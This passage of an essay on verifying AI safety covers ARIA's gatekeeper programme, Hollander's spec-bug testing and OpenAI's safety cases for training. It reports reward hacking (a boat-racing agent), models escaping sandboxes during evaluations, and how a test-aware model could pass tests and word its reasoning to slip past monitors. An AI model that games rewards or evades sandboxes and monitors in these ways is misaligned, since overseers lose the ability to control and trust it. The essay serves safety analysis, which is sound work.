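Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of the objection in their definition, saying that the world model need not be complete and that the detail it needs depends on the safety specification and the system's purpose. A proof that a drone stays inside a fence needs some mechanics and a limit on the wind, but no biology. The definition also permits a set of world models, so engineers who can't decide between two accounts of the wind can require the guarantee to hold under both. Ammann adds run-time monitoring, which checks whether what the system observes still agrees with the world model.

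These replies work for systems with a narrow task but help much less with a general-purpose model. Suppose a man asks a language model whether he should stop taking a heart drug before an operation. The requirement is that the answer does not harm him, but whether it does depends on his illness, what he has left out, how he understands the reply and whether he also asks his surgeon. A world model would have to describe all of this, for him and for everyone else who might ask. Overapproximating doesn't solve this, because if the world model allows for every way a reader could misunderstand an answer, no answer would count as safe. The verifier would then approve only silence, which might also harm him.

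So the approach suits general-purpose models best when their output is limited to a narrow, checkable form. For example, a language model could propose a schedule for a power grid, and a verifier could check the schedule against the grid's equations before anyone used it. Proponents call such a checkpoint a "gatekeeper".

### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

ARIA's programme set out in 2024 to show that gatekeepers work. David Dalrymple, who had proposed the idea with his colleagues, led it. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in important industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

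The plan changed in November 2025. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop the machine learning that the programme would need. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director said he had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. Recent models had also improved so fast that he expected many of the needed abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who has since taken over, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

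ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, funded with £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware that people use. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann's May 2026 account describes plans and funding decisions, but no finished system with a guarantee.

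Ammann cites an older American programme as a precedent. Its engineers built verified components, such as the small operating-system core seL4, into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by hired experts. But verification by proof has taken much more work as systems have grown, and Ammann is betting that AI can change that.

The move to cybersecurity makes the proofs easier to trust because their world model mostly describes processors and programming languages, which people designed to be predictable. But it also moves the programme away from its original question, since a proof that an operating system keeps its users' data separate does not cover the advice a language model gives them.

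### Spec bugs

Yoav Hollander founded Foretellix, which sells testing tools to developers of autonomous vehicles. In *Spec bugs* (2025), he defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want" and calls such bugs perhaps the biggest killer in AI-based autonomous systems. The term covers faults in requirements as well as in specifications.

One of his examples is a delivery robot that stopped at a kerb and kept a woman in a wheelchair from getting off the road. Its designers had presumably thought hard about what the robot might hit, but they probably never considered that it could be dangerous while doing nothing. In another, a military targeting device reset its coordinates to its own position when someone changed the battery, and the soldiers using it called an air strike on themselves.

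Hollander also mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two processor weaknesses that let one program discover another's secrets from small differences in timing. Engineers often use formal methods to verify security, but these weaknesses went unnoticed for about twenty years. A proof that a program never hands over a secret doesn't cover timing unless the description of the machine includes it.

Such faults seem obvious once found, but Hollander doesn't believe anyone can list them in advance. He thinks learning makes the problem worse because developers may start with hardly any specification. For a car that learns to drive from recordings, the first specification amounts to "imitate good human drivers, but drive even safer". The developers then add situations and checks as they discover what they left out.

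He proposes looking for faults the way makers of autonomous vehicles do. Engineers describe many kinds of situation, and a computer generates a huge number of variations and runs the system through them in simulation. Automatic checks flag collisions, near misses and earlier warning signs, such as another driver running a red light. People then sort the results, decide whether the system or the specification is at fault, and aim the next round of tests at whatever has been neglected so far.

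The variations mix different sources of risk. Hollander lists seven, including the weather, the road, the behaviour of other drivers, equipment faults and the country. If each had ten settings, there would be ten million full combinations. But there would be only 2,100 pairs of settings from different sources (21 pairs of sources with 100 combinations each). Each run covers 21 of these, so a few hundred well-chosen runs could cover them all. Hollander recommends broad, shallow mixing because many spec bugs come from two or three unusual things happening together. His example is a robotaxi that collided with a fire engine driving on the wrong side of the road and running a red light.

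Mixing produces strange situations, but somebody still has to recognise that something has gone wrong. In a simulation, a collision check would have passed the delivery robot at the kerb because it touched nobody. Hollander's answer is to study each fault found and generalise from it. Someone who knows about the robot might ask whether a parked robotaxi could block an escape route in a tsunami. This is good practice, but it relies on imagination, and Hollander accepts that testing is never complete. He measures progress by how much risk a team removes per week.

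Hollander thinks the method could also help with language models, which sometimes earn a high score in training without doing what their developers wanted. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Hollander argues that the people who wrote the scoring rule made a similar mistake to the agent's, because it hadn't occurred to them that a player could score highly without winning. If testers keep finding such shortcuts and training penalises them, he expects the model to learn to avoid other shortcuts too. He does not claim this for a model that deliberately deceives its testers.

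His slides offer examples for this claim but no measurements, and his company sells the method. The comparison with cars is also weaker for general-purpose models. A carmaker can restrict a car to certain roads and weather and simulate both fairly well. A language model's developers would have to simulate everyone who might use it, and they have nothing like physics to predict how people behave. But Hollander's method doesn't need a complete world model, since a rough simulation can still reveal a fault. A proof from a rough world model is weaker evidence, because even a valid proof can give false reassurance if the world model is wrong.

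### Safety cases for training

Developers of general-purpose models have turned to safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why their most capable systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. In such a run, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so it may be taking actions on computers long before it has users. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

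The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describe the guidelines in more detail. The main steps rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Repair training tasks that reward cheating | Inspection by AI agents and people |
| Track whether the model recognises tests, and block training above a set level | Tests |
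| Keep the model inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer system | Attacks on the sandbox by versions of the model still in training |
| Monitor the model's actions and raise an alert when it misbehaves | Tests of how much known misbehaviour the monitor catches |
| Pause training automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time | Ordinary code, which engineers could test or prove correct |
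| Have a colleague write a dissenting report, and let each senior reviewer veto the run | Judgement |

None of the steps requires a proof. The dissenting report resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and OpenAI wants the training team to answer it. The reviewers include the chief scientist and the head of safety. If a new weakness in the software undermines the case, the team must start the procedure for pausing every run that relies on it.

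If 3,000 independent attempts to escape the sandbox all fail, the 3/n bound on the chance of success is 1 in 1,000 per attempt. At that rate, a model that made 100,000 similar attempts during training could still escape about 100 times. The bound applies only to the versions of the model that were tested, so developers have to repeat the tests as training continues, as OpenAI recommends.

Assumptions about isolation have already failed in practice. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems in 2026 during evaluations that were supposed to contain them.

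Proof could probably contribute most to sandboxing. A sandbox is hand-written software with a fairly clear specification, such as "no program inside can send anything to the internet", and engineers could prove that its core meets that specification. At least one of ARIA's new projects is about containing AI agents. The proof would hold however the model behaves, just as the proof about the brake monitor held for any network. But it would still depend on a description of the processor, and Spectre showed that such a description can omit behavior that an attacker can exploit. The proof also wouldn't cover what the model does through the connections that people deliberately give it.

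OpenAI draws a similar lesson in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which advises against relying on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and combines the sandbox with monitoring and tests of the model's behaviour, so that one layer can catch what another misses. As with the camera and the radar, how much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. The tests and the monitoring could both fail for the same reason if a model can tell when it is being tested, because it might behave well in the tests and also word its reasoning so that the monitor finds nothing wrong.

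Once a model is in use, developers rely less on the sandbox, because a model that helps people with their work needs access to their files and programs. OpenAI says the model's good behaviour and the controls around it then matter more. The September guidelines do not cover that stage. The evidence for good behaviour comes from watching what the model has done so far.
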